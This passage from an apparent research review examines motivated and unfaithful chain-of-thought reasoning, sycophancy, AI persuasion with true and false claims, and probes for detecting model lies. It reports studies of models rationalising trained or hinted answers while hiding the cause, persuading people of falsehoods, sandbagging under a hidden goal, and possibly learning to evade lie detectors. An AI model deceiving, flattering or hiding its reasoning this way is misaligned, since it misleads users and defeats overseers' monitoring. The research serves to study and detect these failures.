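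A stronger model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, scored the reasoning from 1 (genuine) to 5 (motivated), and motivated reasoning rose in all five settings. To check these scores, one author rated 50 traces from one setting on the same scale. The scores matched exactly in 27 cases and were within one point in 46. When shown the traces, a small reviewing model approved a growing number of answers that it rejected without them, but Gemini did so in no more than 2 of 60 cases.

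Gemini may have given traces lower scores for genuine reasoning partly because they reached answers the principles forbid. It knew the principles, and its scores fell closely in step with obedience. The author's ratings could have the same problem. It would help to include traces that disobey candidly, for instance by stating that the principle is bad, and see whether they score as genuine.

Comparing two models within the experiment gives better evidence of slanted reasoning. Howe and Carroll trained one model towards safe options and another towards risky ones, starting from the same weights. Each model then defended its trained choice against principles that favoured the other choice, so the difference between their arguments must come from training.

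The prompt may have encouraged motivated reasoning. In the four settings about choices, it asked the model to say which option it thought correct before working through the principles, which comes close to asking for a rationalisation. When Howe and Carroll removed that step, the models obeyed more often overall, but motivated reasoning still usually increased with training, though less smoothly. They ran each experiment once, on one family of models. They also doubt that any leading developer would train entirely on examples that conflict with its own principles, and they leave open what a small share of such examples would do.

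Howe and Carroll distinguish motivated reasoning from unfaithful reasoning, in which the trace is an inaccurate record of how the model reached its answer. Suppose our car seller writes in his diary that the grinding is probably the cold, that the last owner would have mentioned a fault, and that mechanics exaggerate. His reasoning is motivated, but the diary records it faithfully, and a buyer who read it would believe the car was sound. Another seller might inspect the gearbox carefully, find it healthy, and then misreport his good reasoning by telling the buyer that he was relying on the make's reputation.

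The first seller's diary matches his thoughts, so comparing the two would reveal nothing. One would have to compare his reasoning with the evidence about the car. Similarly, a method that checks whether a trace reflects what happens inside a model could pass a trace that is thoroughly misleading. Howe and Carroll didn't test whether their traces reflected what happened inside the model. They raise the possibility that a model sincerely believes its distorted reasoning, which would make it more like the self-deceived seller than the liar.

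### The hint that the trace leaves out

In *Catching rationalization in the act*, Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) looked inside models whose traces did leave something out. They used hints instead of training. Three small models (Qwen-3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-4B) answered multiple-choice questions from four collections covering general knowledge, algebra, science and common sense. Each model answered every question without a hint, then again with a hint towards each option in turn. The hint was an expert's opinion, a tag in the question's metadata, or an answer the model had supposedly already given.

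Mirtaheri and Belkin called a response "motivated" if the model switched to the hinted option, "aligned" if it would have chosen that option anyway, and "resistant" if it kept a different answer. The supposed earlier answer produced the most switching and the metadata tag the least. Models were most resistant on algebra and switched most on common sense, where answers are more debatable. For the expert and metadata hints, Mirtaheri and Belkin then discarded every trace that mentioned the hint.

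A probe applied before the first word of reasoning separated motivated from aligned responses about as well as GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model that had been given the whole trace and the hint. A probe applied after the reasoning did better than GPT-5-nano, by a good margin in Qwen and Gemma and a smaller one in Llama. Mirtaheri and Belkin also used probes before any reasoning to separate motivated responses from all the others. These had AUROCs between 65% and 82%, compared with 50% for guessing, so the outcome was only partly predictable at that point.

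The comparison with GPT-5-nano somewhat favours the probes because they were trained on thousands of labelled responses to similar questions, while GPT-5-nano had only written instructions. A larger reviewer, or one given examples, might have done better.

Even so, the experiment shows that a model can encode the cause of its answer when its text omits it. The hint caused the answer, since the model answered the same question differently without it. Random switching can't explain much of this, because models rarely switched to an option that wasn't hinted. At the end of the trace, a separate probe identified the option the hint had favoured more than 86% of the time in Qwen and Gemma. However, it could often do so when the model had rejected the hint, so the presence of this information doesn't show that the model used it.

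A trace may also leave out a hint for lack of space. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that any short narrative must omit most of what a network computes. When they allowed models more text, mentions of the hint became much more common, reaching 90% in some settings. But hints and tight limits don't explain every unfaithful trace. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, asked models separately whether X was bigger than Y and whether Y was bigger than X, and sometimes got plausible arguments for contradictory answers.

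### Does the answer come first?

Mirtaheri and Belkin suggest that a model may commit to the hinted option early and then write a justification. *Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning* proposes instead that a model makes many small choices as it reasons, and that hidden information slightly biases each one. This second view is closer to Kunda's account, in which people reach the conclusion they want only if they can build a decent case for it.

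There is good evidence that models sometimes have an answer before they start reasoning. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) trained probes to predict a model's final answer from its activations just before the reasoning trace. The results for Google's Gemma 2 9B show when these probes work.

| Task | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning | AUROC of the probe before reasoning |
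|---|---|---|---|
| Is this social behaviour acceptable? | 89.8% | 88.6% | 99.6% |
| Does this statement contain an anachronism? | 87.4% | 87.8% | 99.9% |
| Is this sentence about sport plausible? | 77.8% | 89.0% | 95.6% |
| Does this conclusion follow? | 65.4% | 89.6% | 87.8% |

The probe predicts the answer almost perfectly on tasks where reasoning doesn't improve accuracy. It does worst on logical deduction, where reasoning helps most, presumably because the model is still working out the answer.

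Cox and colleagues then altered the activations to push models towards the wrong answer. When this worked, some traces invented a premise, such as "Lionel Messi is a basketball player", and others stated true premises but drew a conclusion that didn't follow. These correspond to the two parts of the equation above, because the first kind of trace changes the reasoning and the second changes only the link between the reasoning and the answer.

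Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, ran a similar experiment on decisions about whether to use a tool. A user asked a model to play "Baby Shark" when its only tool set the volume. Without intervention, the model explained that it couldn't play music. After Esakkiraja and colleagues pushed its activations towards using a tool, it reasoned its way to setting the volume to 100. At the strongest setting, the pushes reversed between 11% and 79% of decisions when models reasoned first, and the reasoning traces often defended the new decision. This shows that a model can build a case for a conclusion imposed on it, but the experiment didn't measure how often models do so when nobody interferes.

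A misleading reasoning trace can also change a model's early answer. Cox and colleagues found that replacing a trace with a misleading one reversed more than half of the answers about anachronisms in every model they tested, even though the models didn't need a trace to answer those questions. So saying that models decide first and reason afterwards overstates the case, even on easy tasks.

On harder problems, much of the reasoning contributes to the answer. In *Reasoning Theater* (2026), Boppana, Ma and colleagues studied two much larger models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B. On questions that mainly required recall, probes could predict the final answer long before a reader of the trace could. On graduate-level science questions, probes and readers both started near chance and improved at similar rates, especially for DeepSeek-R1. In *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026), small models solving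 school maths problems were right 14% of the time if stopped after the second step, 27% after the third and 56% if allowed to finish.

A probe that seems to reveal a decision partway through a trace may be picking up the next word instead, as Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) warn in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*. Just before a model mentioned a wrong candidate, their probe could identify that candidate 97% of the time. A similar probe could identify the eventual answer only 22% of the time, close to the 19% expected by chance. In another model, with a different task and probe, the final answer was easier to identify than the candidate, so the warning doesn't overturn Boppana and colleagues' findings. It also matters less for probes applied before the trace begins, when the model usually isn't about to name an option.

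The task therefore probably affects how slanted a trace can be. Howe and Carroll chose problems that a model can answer without a trace, and they suggest that problems requiring real computation might produce less motivated reasoning. None of these experiments tested that directly.

### Is "motivated" more than a word for "trained"?

With people, it was hard to tell the effect of wishes from that of earlier beliefs. Hints raise a similar problem for models, because an expert's or a user's opinion is evidence about the answer. Mirtaheri and Belkin count a switch to the hinted option as motivated whether that option is right or wrong, so their label also covers models that sensibly accepted a good hint. One can still fault such a model for not saying it relied on the expert.

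Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, tested whether models agree with false claims to please users or because they give the claims too much weight. They gave two OpenAI models (GPT-5.6 Luna and Terra) and two Anthropic models (Claude Sonnet 5 and Opus 5) questions that each could answer correctly, along with a claim supporting a wrong option. Models adopted the claim more often when it came from an apparently credible source than when it came from the user. They also adopted it more often when the source's stated accuracy was higher. When the user and a credible source backed different wrong answers, models that changed their answers chose the source's more often than the user's.

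Shapira and colleagues also varied who would see the answer, telling the models either that the user would see it or that only a private grader would. The user's false claim had about the same effect in both conditions, which is some evidence against the view that the models were reasoning towards approval. But they told the models in both conditions that only factual correctness would count, so neither condition offered much reason to flatter the user. A habit created by approval training could also persist when the user won't see the answer.

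Weighing evidence and pleasing users may be hard to separate inside the model too. When Shapira and colleagues removed a tiny set of weights that supported agreement with users' false claims, models also became less responsive to corrections from reliable sources. Models that agreed more with users also tended to accept more corrections from reliable sources. In a test that also included correct suggestions, Claude Sonnet 5 adopted the user's answer 78% of the time and a trustworthy source's 98% of the time, compared with 21% and 27% for Claude Opus 5. A model that seems independent of users may just be less responsive to correction in general.

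Howe and Carroll's use of "motivated" is easier to defend. Their models had a trained preference for an outcome, kept to it against explicit instructions, and produced arguments that supported it. But human motives also respond to circumstances. The heavy coffee drinkers in Kunda's experiment stopped resisting the evidence when the disease sounded mild. A comparable test would be to tell a trained model that the other option now earns the reward. If the model then argued for that option, a goal would be a reasonable explanation. If it kept defending the old one, it would look more like the dog that keeps whining at a sceptical audience.

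Attempts to reproduce the human findings directly also give little support to the analogy. Pate, He and colleagues (2026), in *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs*, repeated four studies of political motivated reasoning with base language models. The models didn't behave as those studies would lead us to expect people to behave. This doesn't conflict with Howe and Carroll's result, because they created the preference themselves. But it suggests that models resemble people more in their finished arguments than in the process that produces them.

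### Would the model give the true answer if asked separately?

A model can encode the hint "An expert favours B" whether it thinks B is true, thinks B is false or is unsure, so encoding the hint isn't the same as knowing that B is false. Mirtaheri and Belkin's probe for motivated responses might have detected that the hint conflicted with the answer the model would otherwise give. It might equally have detected that the model was unsure and therefore easy to sway. They say they don't yet know which features the probe relied on.

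Asking the model in a fresh conversation is a simpler test. *Understanding, Predicting, and Steering LLM Behavior via Representational Effective Theory* (2026) did this with models that went along with false assumptions in users' questions. Outside the original conversation, two models chose the true statement over the false one more than 98% of the time. The figure was still above 95% for conversations in which they had given in on the first turn. The paper concludes that ignorance can't explain why they gave in. That seems right, although choosing between two statements is easier than noticing a false assumption unprompted.

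This result can be reconciled with Shapira and colleagues' finding that models follow a false claim even when only a private grader will see the answer, because the private grader's question still included the false claim, while the fresh conversation removed it. A model could store the truth and still give too much weight to what the user said while the claim is in its context. The separate question shows what the model can retrieve afterwards, but not whether it encoded the claim as false while agreeing with it.

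In its report on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic describes a case where the correct answer was plainly present in the model's reasoning. During training, the model worked on a geometry problem whose answer was 24, but a labelling error rewarded 48. The model repeatedly calculated 24 but kept writing 48, remarked that a demon must have possessed it, and finally submitted 48. Anthropic traced the wrong answer to an internal feature that was already active while the model was reading the problem. Anthropic hadn't seen such distressed behaviour in ordinary pilot use.

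This model had learned to give the rewarded answer without learning to argue for it, and its trace was very candid. It may have differed from Howe and Carroll's models because of the subject matter. A model can easily make a plausible case for preferring either a safe option or a risky one, but it can hardly make one that 24 is 48 when a short calculation shows otherwise. Kunda's extraverts were similarly unable to persuade themselves that they were introverts.

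It also often has no true answer. The falsehood in those traces was mostly the claim that a recommendation respected the principles. Howe and Carroll's small reviewer, the same Llama model before training, flagged some of these violations when it saw only the answers. The trained model may have kept that ability and not used it, or training may have changed how it interpreted the principles. One could test this by showing the trained model its own answers, without the traces, in a new conversation and asking whether they comply.

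## Are language models more convincing when they argue for what they believe?

Someone reading a model's answer sees only the words, so belief can make the model more persuasive only by changing them, perhaps through better reasons or a more confident tone. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) looked for this effect by having models argue for and against views they seemed to hold.

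Carro and colleagues tested an assumption behind debate, a proposed way of supervising models that know more than their supervisors do. Two models argue opposite sides of a question, and a person or a weaker model decides who is right. This works only if a lie is harder to argue convincingly than to refute. In earlier experiments, whoever defended the wrong answer counted as the liar, but a debater who believes a wrong answer isn't lying. Carro and colleagues therefore used subjective questions and measured each model's opinion beforehand.

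Carro and colleagues began with 300 questions, mostly moral dilemmas. One asked whether a scientist should keep working on a project after realising that the military will probably use it for mass destruction. Four models (OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash) answered each question five times, then answered reworded versions. The researchers dropped every question on which any model's view changed with the wording, which left 145.

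The models then debated in pairs, with a less capable model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, as the judge. Each debater had three turns of about 200 words. In one format, both debaters wrote at the same time, and each argued both sides of every question. In another, they took turns, and the judge tended to favour whoever spoke second.

Carro and colleagues summarised the results with Elo ratings, a system best known from chess. They chose the ratings *E* so that the following formula came as close as possible to the actual results:

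$$P(\text{debater 1 beats debater 2}) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(E_2 - E_1)/400}}.$$

Debaters with equal ratings each win half the time. A debater rated 100 points higher than its opponent wins about 64% of debates, and one rated 200 points higher wins about 76%. When debaters wrote at the same time, o3 had a rating of 110.7 and Gemini −88.3. The formula predicts that o3 would win 76% of their debates, and o3 won 80%.

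Four language models each received one rating for defending their own view and another for opposing it, to isolate the effect of belief. All four had higher ratings when defending their own view. They also won more often when doing so in "consultancy", where a single model tries to convince a judge who asks it questions.

Carro and colleagues then had another model, GPT-5-chat, compare individual arguments without telling it which ones matched the debater's view. It rated the arguments *against* a model's own view as clearer, more relevant and better supported by evidence. So the models won more debates when they argued for their own view, even though this judge rated those arguments worse.

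### Did belief win the debates?

Some of the questions have an obvious answer, such as whether a judge should accept a large bribe to rule for a defendant who is clearly guilty. Developers train models to reject bribery, so a model that argues against the bribe is defending both its own view and the easier side. Making each debater argue both sides gives a fair comparison between models, but it doesn't separate the effect of belief from the effect of having the easier side, because most of the models still hold the easier side.

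Claude 3.5 Haiku probably shared many of these views. When debaters wrote at the same time, an average of 84.5% of its verdicts on a question favoured the same side, whoever was defending it. Carro and colleagues infer that its own opinions played a substantial role. Suppose it ignored the arguments entirely, chose its preferred side 84.5% of the time, and agreed with the debaters on 80% of questions (an invented figure). A model defending its own view would then win

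$$0.8 \times 0.845 + 0.2 \times 0.155 \approx 71\%$$

of its debates. That corresponds to a lead of about 150 Elo points, more than the 98 points that separated o3 from Claude Sonnet 4, even though belief contributed nothing.

The debaters' instructions may also have put them at a disadvantage when they argued against their own views. The prompts described a judge who was likely to disagree with the model, such as a vindictive person who favoured vigilante justice. The real judge had no such character and had instructions to be objective. A model arguing against its own view may have appealed to a desire for revenge that the judge didn't have.

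This could also help explain why the two judges gave different verdicts. Claude 3.5 Haiku judged which side was right, while GPT-5-chat judged which argument was better, and a reader can admire a defence of bribery but still reject it. Carro and colleagues suggest that lying takes effort and produces more elaborate stories, though they doubt that this is true of models as well as people. A simpler explanation is that the side that is harder to defend needs more argument, whoever defends it.

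Carro and colleagues acknowledge that they used no human judges and that their measure of belief is relatively weak. A model that has learned to condemn bribery when asked will do so consistently, whatever it encodes about bribery. Their significance tests for the debates compare one model with another, not a model's own side with the opposing one.

A better test would use questions that the debaters disagree on. If o3 favours keeping a promise and GPT-4o favours breaking it, researchers could compare how often "keep it" wins when each model defends it, after adjusting for each model's general debating skill. This would hold the question, the side and the judge constant. Without such a comparison, the experiment is weak evidence that belief helps a model persuade.

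The models' choices don't suggest that they relied on sincerity either. When Carro and colleagues described the judge before letting the models choose a side, the models often abandoned their own view for the one the judge seemed to prefer, which they rarely did without a description.

### Sounding sure without believing

Asad and colleagues asked three main models, Qwen3-32B, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4.7-Flash, to rate their answers to 734 prompts for truth and for defence. The prompts came from three collections, two of which put models under pressure to mislead without asking them to, for example by giving them conflicting incentives. Another model, GPT-5-Nano, read each answer and the reasoning behind it and classified the answer as deceptive or not.

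On one of these collections, with ordinary instructions, Qwen rated its flagged answers 0.35 for truth and 0.56 for defence on average, compared with 0.81 and 0.74 for its other answers. So it rated its deceptive answers as much less likely to be true than its honest ones, but only somewhat harder to defend. Asad and colleagues then showed Qwen and GLM their own answers in new conversations that contained only the question and the answer. The flagged answers still got average truth ratings of 0.16 to 0.56, compared with 0.77 to 0.81 for the others, so the low ratings were not only an effect of the original instructions.

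Training can also raise a model's willingness to defend deceptive answers without changing how true it rates them. Asad and colleagues trained Qwen on almost 22,000 ethical dilemmas paired with the unethical choice. On the two collections not used in this training, its defence ratings rose by about 0.1 under ordinary instructions, while its truth ratings hardly changed. When they later showed the retrained model its own deceptive answers one at a time, it labelled at least 95% of them as deceptive.

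The finding that readers preferred the answer with the higher defence rating comes from a small test in which students chose which of two answers was more likely to influence them. After Asad and colleagues removed ties, 47 comparisons remained, and the students picked the higher-rated answer in 37 of them. Each pair contained one answer from the original Qwen and one from the retrained version, so the students may have been responding to something else the training changed.

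In a separate task, students rated how confident each answer sounded. They gave an average of 7.4 out of 10 to answers they judged deceptive and 7.9 to those they judged honest. People who look for signs of doubt in a model's writing would find few.

Both answers in each of the 47 pairs were deceptive, so the test can't show whether a believed falsehood would have done better. Asad and colleagues had models trained to answer wrongly after an irrelevant trigger, and these appeared to believe their false answers, but the reader test didn't include them.

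### Selling true and false answers to people

*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) measured how deliberate deception by a model affects people's accuracy. Participants took a ten-question quiz on trivia, illusions and forecasts, with two possible answers to each question. Some worked alone, while others chatted with a partner, either another participant or Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For each question, the partner was randomly assigned to argue for the right answer or the wrong one. Quiz takers were paid for correct answers, and human partners were paid for persuading them.

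| Partner | Right answers when the partner argued for the truth | Right answers when the partner argued for a falsehood |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.2% | 70.2% |
| Paid human | 78.0% | 62.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.4% | 55.1% |

Claude lowered accuracy by 15 points when it misled people and raised it by 12 when it helped them. These changes aren't directly comparable because only about 30% of answers would have been wrong without a partner, so Claude had more right answers to change than wrong ones. Its honest help removed about 41% of the wrong answers, while its deception removed about 22% of the right ones. For human partners, the figures were 26% and 11%. By this measure, truth was roughly twice as persuasive as falsehood for both Claude and people.

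That advantage could come from the claim being true rather than from the speaker believing it. A quiz taker may half remember the right answer, and a true claim usually has better evidence behind it. Neither would help a speaker who sincerely believed the wrong answer.

Claude presumably knew the answers to many of the trivia questions, and so knew that some of its false answers were false. It was still better at persuading people of false answers than humans who had money at stake. This implies that a model doesn't need to believe a claim to persuade people of it, though a sincere model might have been more persuasive.

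Confident wording may explain some of Claude's advantage over human partners. Liu and colleagues estimate that words such as "completely" and "totally" accounted for about 1.5 points of its roughly 8-point lead. They estimated this statistically and did not test the effect of changing the words, so something else that accompanied the words may have persuaded people. DeepSeek v3, which they tested in a follow-up, used such words more often than Claude but was less persuasive overall. A model can also use these words whether it internally represents its claim as true or false.

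Claude's deception became less effective as the quiz went on. People followed its wrong suggestions about 1.6 percentage points less with each question, but there was no clear decline in how often they followed its right ones. When people stayed at least 80% confident in the right answer despite Claude's arguments, they later followed its advice 60.5% of the time, down from 72.6%. They showed no such change towards human partners. This resembles the harm Trivers's liar suffers when caught, but the quiz takers were reacting to bad advice, and an honestly mistaken model would have given them the same reason for distrust.

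A model can also become less accurate when its developers make it more persuasive. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, tested 19 models on 707 political issues with almost 77,000 participants and checked 466,769 of the models' claims. Further training raised persuasiveness by as much as 51%, and different prompts raised it by as much as 27%. Where these methods increased persuasiveness, they also made the models' claims less accurate.

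So inaccuracy doesn't prevent persuasion. But we can't tell from accuracy whether a model lied. A model that has to produce many facts quickly may invent some without ever computing whether they are true, which would be unrepresented deception if training rewarded the habit. We also don't know whether the false claims persuaded anyone. If a model makes ten claims instead of five, the additional true ones may persuade people while the additional false ones lower its accuracy.

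The length and speed of a model's replies matter more clearly than whether it believes what it argues. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared models with 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the policy positions they expected to argue best, spent about eight paid hours researching them, and could win up to £1,000. The models still shifted people's opinions by 4.6 points more on a 100-point scale. They wrote 294 words per reply and answered almost at once, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half.

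In a second experiment, 43 of the debaters returned after coaching that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. They still lost by 4.1 points. But when the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, its lead disappeared (0.0 points, with a margin of error of about 1.6). The lead apparently depended on how much the AI could write, and a model can write a great deal about claims it doesn't believe. More facts don't always help, though, since the debaters made 54% more checkable claims per conversation after coaching but didn't become measurably more persuasive.

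The experiment doesn't rule out an effect of belief, since nobody measured what the models or the debaters believed. But the AI did 4.2 points worse with limits on the length and speed of its responses, so someone comparing sincere and lying models could easily mistake a difference in length for an effect of sincerity.

### A believer, a liar and a model that doesn't care

None of these experiments has one version of a model make a false claim sincerely and another version make the same claim as a lie. Researchers could test this by making three versions of a single model and having each argue for the same falsehoods, such as that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F.

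| Version | How to make it | What to confirm first |
|---|---|---|
| Believer | Train it on documents that take the false claim for granted | It uses the claim in other tasks and defends it when challenged |
| Liar | Leave its knowledge intact and tell it to argue for the falsehood | It gives the true answer when asked separately |
| Indifferent | Reward it for readers' approval, whichever answer is true | Changing the facts it has doesn't change what it tells readers |

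Some readers would have no way to check the model's claim, while others would get a few minutes to search the web and question the model. The researchers should assign readers to these conditions at random rather than compare professional bakers with other readers, because the two groups differ in more than their knowledge of ovens. A fourth version of the model, which believes the true temperature and argues for it, would show how much more convincing a claim is when it is true.

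The believer will have read thousands of documents full of invented reasons for 450°F, and those reasons could make it persuasive even if belief adds nothing. The liar therefore needs the same material, perhaps in its prompt with a note that it is false. The researchers would also have to give all three versions the same length limit. Another model could then rewrite the answers in a uniform tone while keeping their reasons, which would show whether the believer's advantage had come from tone or, if it survived, probably from choosing better reasons.

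If Trivers's argument applies to models, the believer should beat the liar, and by a wider margin when readers can ask questions. If knowing the truth helps a deceiver get past checks, the liar should do better with readers who can check. The indifferent version has no truth to hide, but it also has no consistent false picture to draw on. If it did as well as the believer, and both beat the liar, the advantage would come from not having a truth to hide.

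To have the usual 80% chance of detecting a difference between 50% and 55% of readers accepting a claim, the experiment would need about 1,600 people per group. Three versions and two kinds of reader make six groups, or about 9,400 people. Testing whether the believer's advantage changes when readers can check would take about twice as many people per group for a change of the same size. These numbers are large for a laboratory experiment but much smaller than the 77,000 people who took part in the political study.

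An easier first step would use the two triggered models that rated their own false answers as probably true. Readers could compare those answers with the false answers the same models give to the same questions when the trigger is absent and the prompt tells them to lie.

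## What can a lie detector find when no falsehood is represented?

Readers see only a model's words, but its developers can also look at its activations. To build a probe for lies, they collect activations while the model makes statements that they have labelled as lies or as honest answers. The simplest method averages each group and takes the difference:

$$d = \bar{h}_{\text{lie}} - \bar{h}_{\text{honest}}, \qquad s(h) = \frac{h \cdot d}{\lVert d \rVert}.$$

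Here *h* is the list of activations for a new statement, and *s*(*h*) measures how far *h* extends along the direction from honest answers to lies. Suppose the list had two numbers instead of thousands, averaging (4, 1) for lies and (1, 1) for honest answers. The difference is (3, 0), so the score is the first number. A new statement with activations (3.5, 7) scores 3.5, which is above the halfway point of 2.5, so the probe flags it. The 7 doesn't affect the score because the second number has the same average in both groups.

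Many researchers instead fit a logistic regression, which chooses the coefficients that best separate the labelled examples. Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025), in *Caught in the Act*, did this with arguments that Qwen models had written for right and wrong answers to exam questions. Their probes performed at chance on models with 1.5 billion weights, reached 70 to 80% accuracy on the larger ones, and passed 90% on a larger model trained to reason. The smallest models may have been unable to tell right answers from wrong ones, or they may have encoded the difference too faintly for the probes to detect, and the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

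The difference matters because a probe can report only a distinction that the activations contain. If a model's activations follow the same distribution whether its claim is true or false, so does any score computed from them:

$$p(h \mid \text{false}) = p(h \mid \text{true}) \;\Rightarrow\; p(s(h) \mid \text{false}) = p(s(h) \mid \text{true}).$$

When the speaker doesn't represent the falsehood, a lie detector's AUROC is 50%, and neither a better probe nor more examples can raise it. Similarly, a brain scan of a new salesman who repeats the dealership's pitch can't reveal a worn gearbox he doesn't know about.

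A scan might still show that he has no idea about the gearbox, which would be worth knowing. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) argues that a model's internal states mainly reflect whether it is recalling something it has learned, not whether the result is true. Detectors can therefore catch answers that have little to do with what the model has learned about the subject. They do much worse when the model builds a wrong answer out of facts it associates with the subject, because this looks like ordinary recall. For these errors, the detectors' AUROC in LLaMA models was between about 48% and 69%. Such errors are also more plausible, so approval training probably favours them.

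### How well do probes catch knowing lies?

In *Rift*, Nyoma (2026) compared a model that lies about facts it knows with one that has only learned the wrong answers. He fine-tuned GPT-2, a small and old model, to answer questions correctly unless the prompt contained a trigger word, and falsely if it did. He fine-tuned a second copy only on the false answers and called it a "naive liar". For each answer he then computed the residual rank, which is high when the activations are hard to summarise with a few patterns:

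$$RR = 1 - \frac{\sigma_1 + \dots + \sigma_8}{\sigma_1 + \sigma_2 + \dots}.$$

Each σ is the strength of one pattern in the activations, ordered from strongest to weakest, so the formula gives the share left after the first eight. On 20 facts that Nyoma had held back from training, the smaller GPT-2 averaged 0.076 when it answered honestly and 0.165 when it lied. The naive liar averaged 0.077, almost the same as the honest model, so a detector based on this measure would catch the first liar but miss the naive one.

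The size of the gap is less certain. The trigger added a word that neither comparison prompt had, and residual rank rises with length. A few extra tokens could matter a lot in a question of a dozen tokens. Nyoma controlled for length only later, with a different model that he had told to lie. The lies still scored higher in all 20 pairs, but he had padded the honest prompts by repeating one word, which adds length without much variety. He also assumed that the naive liar did not represent the truth internally, but GPT-2 had learned from a lot of web text before he fine-tuned it and may have kept some of the right answers.

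Nyoma asked newer models of 1.5 to 7 billion weights to play a character who believed something false, and the lie had the higher residual rank in all 92 pairs he tested. Residual rank was also higher when models invented their own lies to win a bluffing game. But in the smallest of these models, wrong answers given out of ignorance also scored higher than honest ones (0.208 against 0.176), so the measure partly reflected uncertainty.

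Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Lies*, worked with larger models and tried to separate what a model knows from the kind of character it is playing. They used Liars' Bench, a collection of 72,863 lies and honest answers from four models. Some of the lies are false denials of knowledge, in which a model says it can't answer a hazardous question that it has answered before. The collection also includes true denials, and when a true and a false denial both read "I do not know the answer.", a detector can't tell them apart by their wording.

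Al Zami and colleagues derived what they call a persona direction by having each model play deceptive characters, such as a spin doctor, and honest ones, such as an archivist, and taking the difference between the average activations. They derived a knowledge direction from 60 questions that the model could answer and 60 that nobody could, such as questions about unrecorded private details of real places. They wrote the same denials into the model's reply after every question, so the two kinds of question couldn't be told apart from the reply. They then tested both directions on identically worded denials.

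| Model | Best persona direction | Knowledge direction | Top of the range for random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 72.1% | 79.3% | 73.3% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 78.4% | 84.0% | 75.5% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 55.0% | 60.2% | 58.4% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 62.4% | 58.5% | 62.2% |

These figures are AUROCs. The last column matters because some random directions will separate any two groups fairly well by luck. The knowledge direction did clearly better than luck on Llama (78 lies and 112 honest denials) and Mistral (494 and 729), barely better on Qwen, and no better on Gemma, which had only 34 lies. The persona direction did clearly better than luck only on Mistral. It did much better on other kinds of lie, and averaged 90% over five Llama datasets.

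The knowledge direction may partly reflect the questions. A classifier that saw only the text of the questions could tell answerable from unanswerable ones 95% of the time, and the lies and honest denials in the test set were also responses to different questions. Al Zami and colleagues say their result is consistent with the direction tracking what the model knows, but doesn't establish that it does.

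If the direction does read knowledge, it could help with confident claims about things the model doesn't know. Used as a lie detector, it would score such a claim like an honest denial, because the model lacks the answer in both cases. But a monitor could look for confident assertions paired with a reading of "doesn't know". Nobody in these experiments tested that. The direction might also help with a possibility that Sam Marks and others raised in 2026, and that Al Zami and colleagues mention: a model could deceive by switching to an ignorant character who never lies. A persona direction would have little to detect in that case, which is closer to Trivers's theory than anything else in the work on probes.

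A detector with a good AUROC can still perform poorly, even on knowing lies. One supervised probe ranked Llama's false denials of knowledge above honest answers 94% of the time, but it caught none of the 139 denials when Al Zami and colleagues used the benchmark's usual threshold, which flags 1% of answers to ordinary instructions. When they instead set a separate threshold for each dataset, flagging 1% of its honest answers, none of the six detectors they tested this way caught more than 47% of the lies on any model.

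Suppose 100 of a model's 10,000 answers are lies. A detector that catches 47% of lies and flags 1% of honest answers will flag 47 lies and 99 honest answers, so about two-thirds of its flags are false alarms. This may be good enough for choosing which answers to check, but not for punishing a model. Training a model against a detector may also teach it to hide the signals the detector uses.

### Why is it hard to collect examples of real deception?

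A probe learns from labelled examples, and Smith and colleagues argue that researchers don't yet have enough reliably labelled examples of strategic deception. Many of those they have come from invented scenarios. In MASK, a popular test of honesty, one prompt casts the model as a secret service agent who wants to hide a security breach from the President. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro replied in the style of a novel, describing its posture and steady voice. When Smith and colleagues asked Gemini who would probably write prompts like those in MASK, it often guessed an AI safety researcher. Like an actor who says something false on stage, the model may not have been trying to fool anyone, and a probe trained on such replies might learn to detect acting.

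Another test used a question whose right answer would supposedly help the user build a biological weapon, with instructions to reply with a single letter. Google's Gemma 3 often chose a wrong letter and then explained that it had done so to disrupt the user's plan. Since it disclosed this, it probably wasn't trying to fool the user.

Researchers can avoid some of this guesswork by using the reasoning trace to label examples, since a model that writes out a plan to deceive clearly intends to deceive. But they will then label a lie as honest whenever the model didn't write about it. They could end up with a probe that detects only talk of deception and have no way to notice.

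Even if researchers leave intent aside and look only for known falsehoods, which seems easier, they still have to show that the model knew the truth. Anthropic researchers studying lie detection counted a model's false statements as lies only after gathering separate evidence, in each setting, that it had accurate knowledge. According to Al Zami and colleagues, Alan Cooney and others found in 2026 that models fine-tuned to lie often don't hold the belief they are supposed to deny. Detectors that read activations did much worse on new models whose beliefs Cooney's group had verified.

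*Telling FIBS* (2026) describes what looks like a case of a model saying something false without representing it as false. Its probes worked well on every model with a trained-in hidden goal except one, which had learned to underperform at maths. When this model denied having a hidden goal, the probe's AUROC was 63%. Further tests suggested that the model may not have believed it had the goal, in which case the probe was right not to flag the denial. The AUROC rose to 93% when the prompt contained an example of the hidden behaviour, apparently because the model now had evidence against its denial and was therefore lying.

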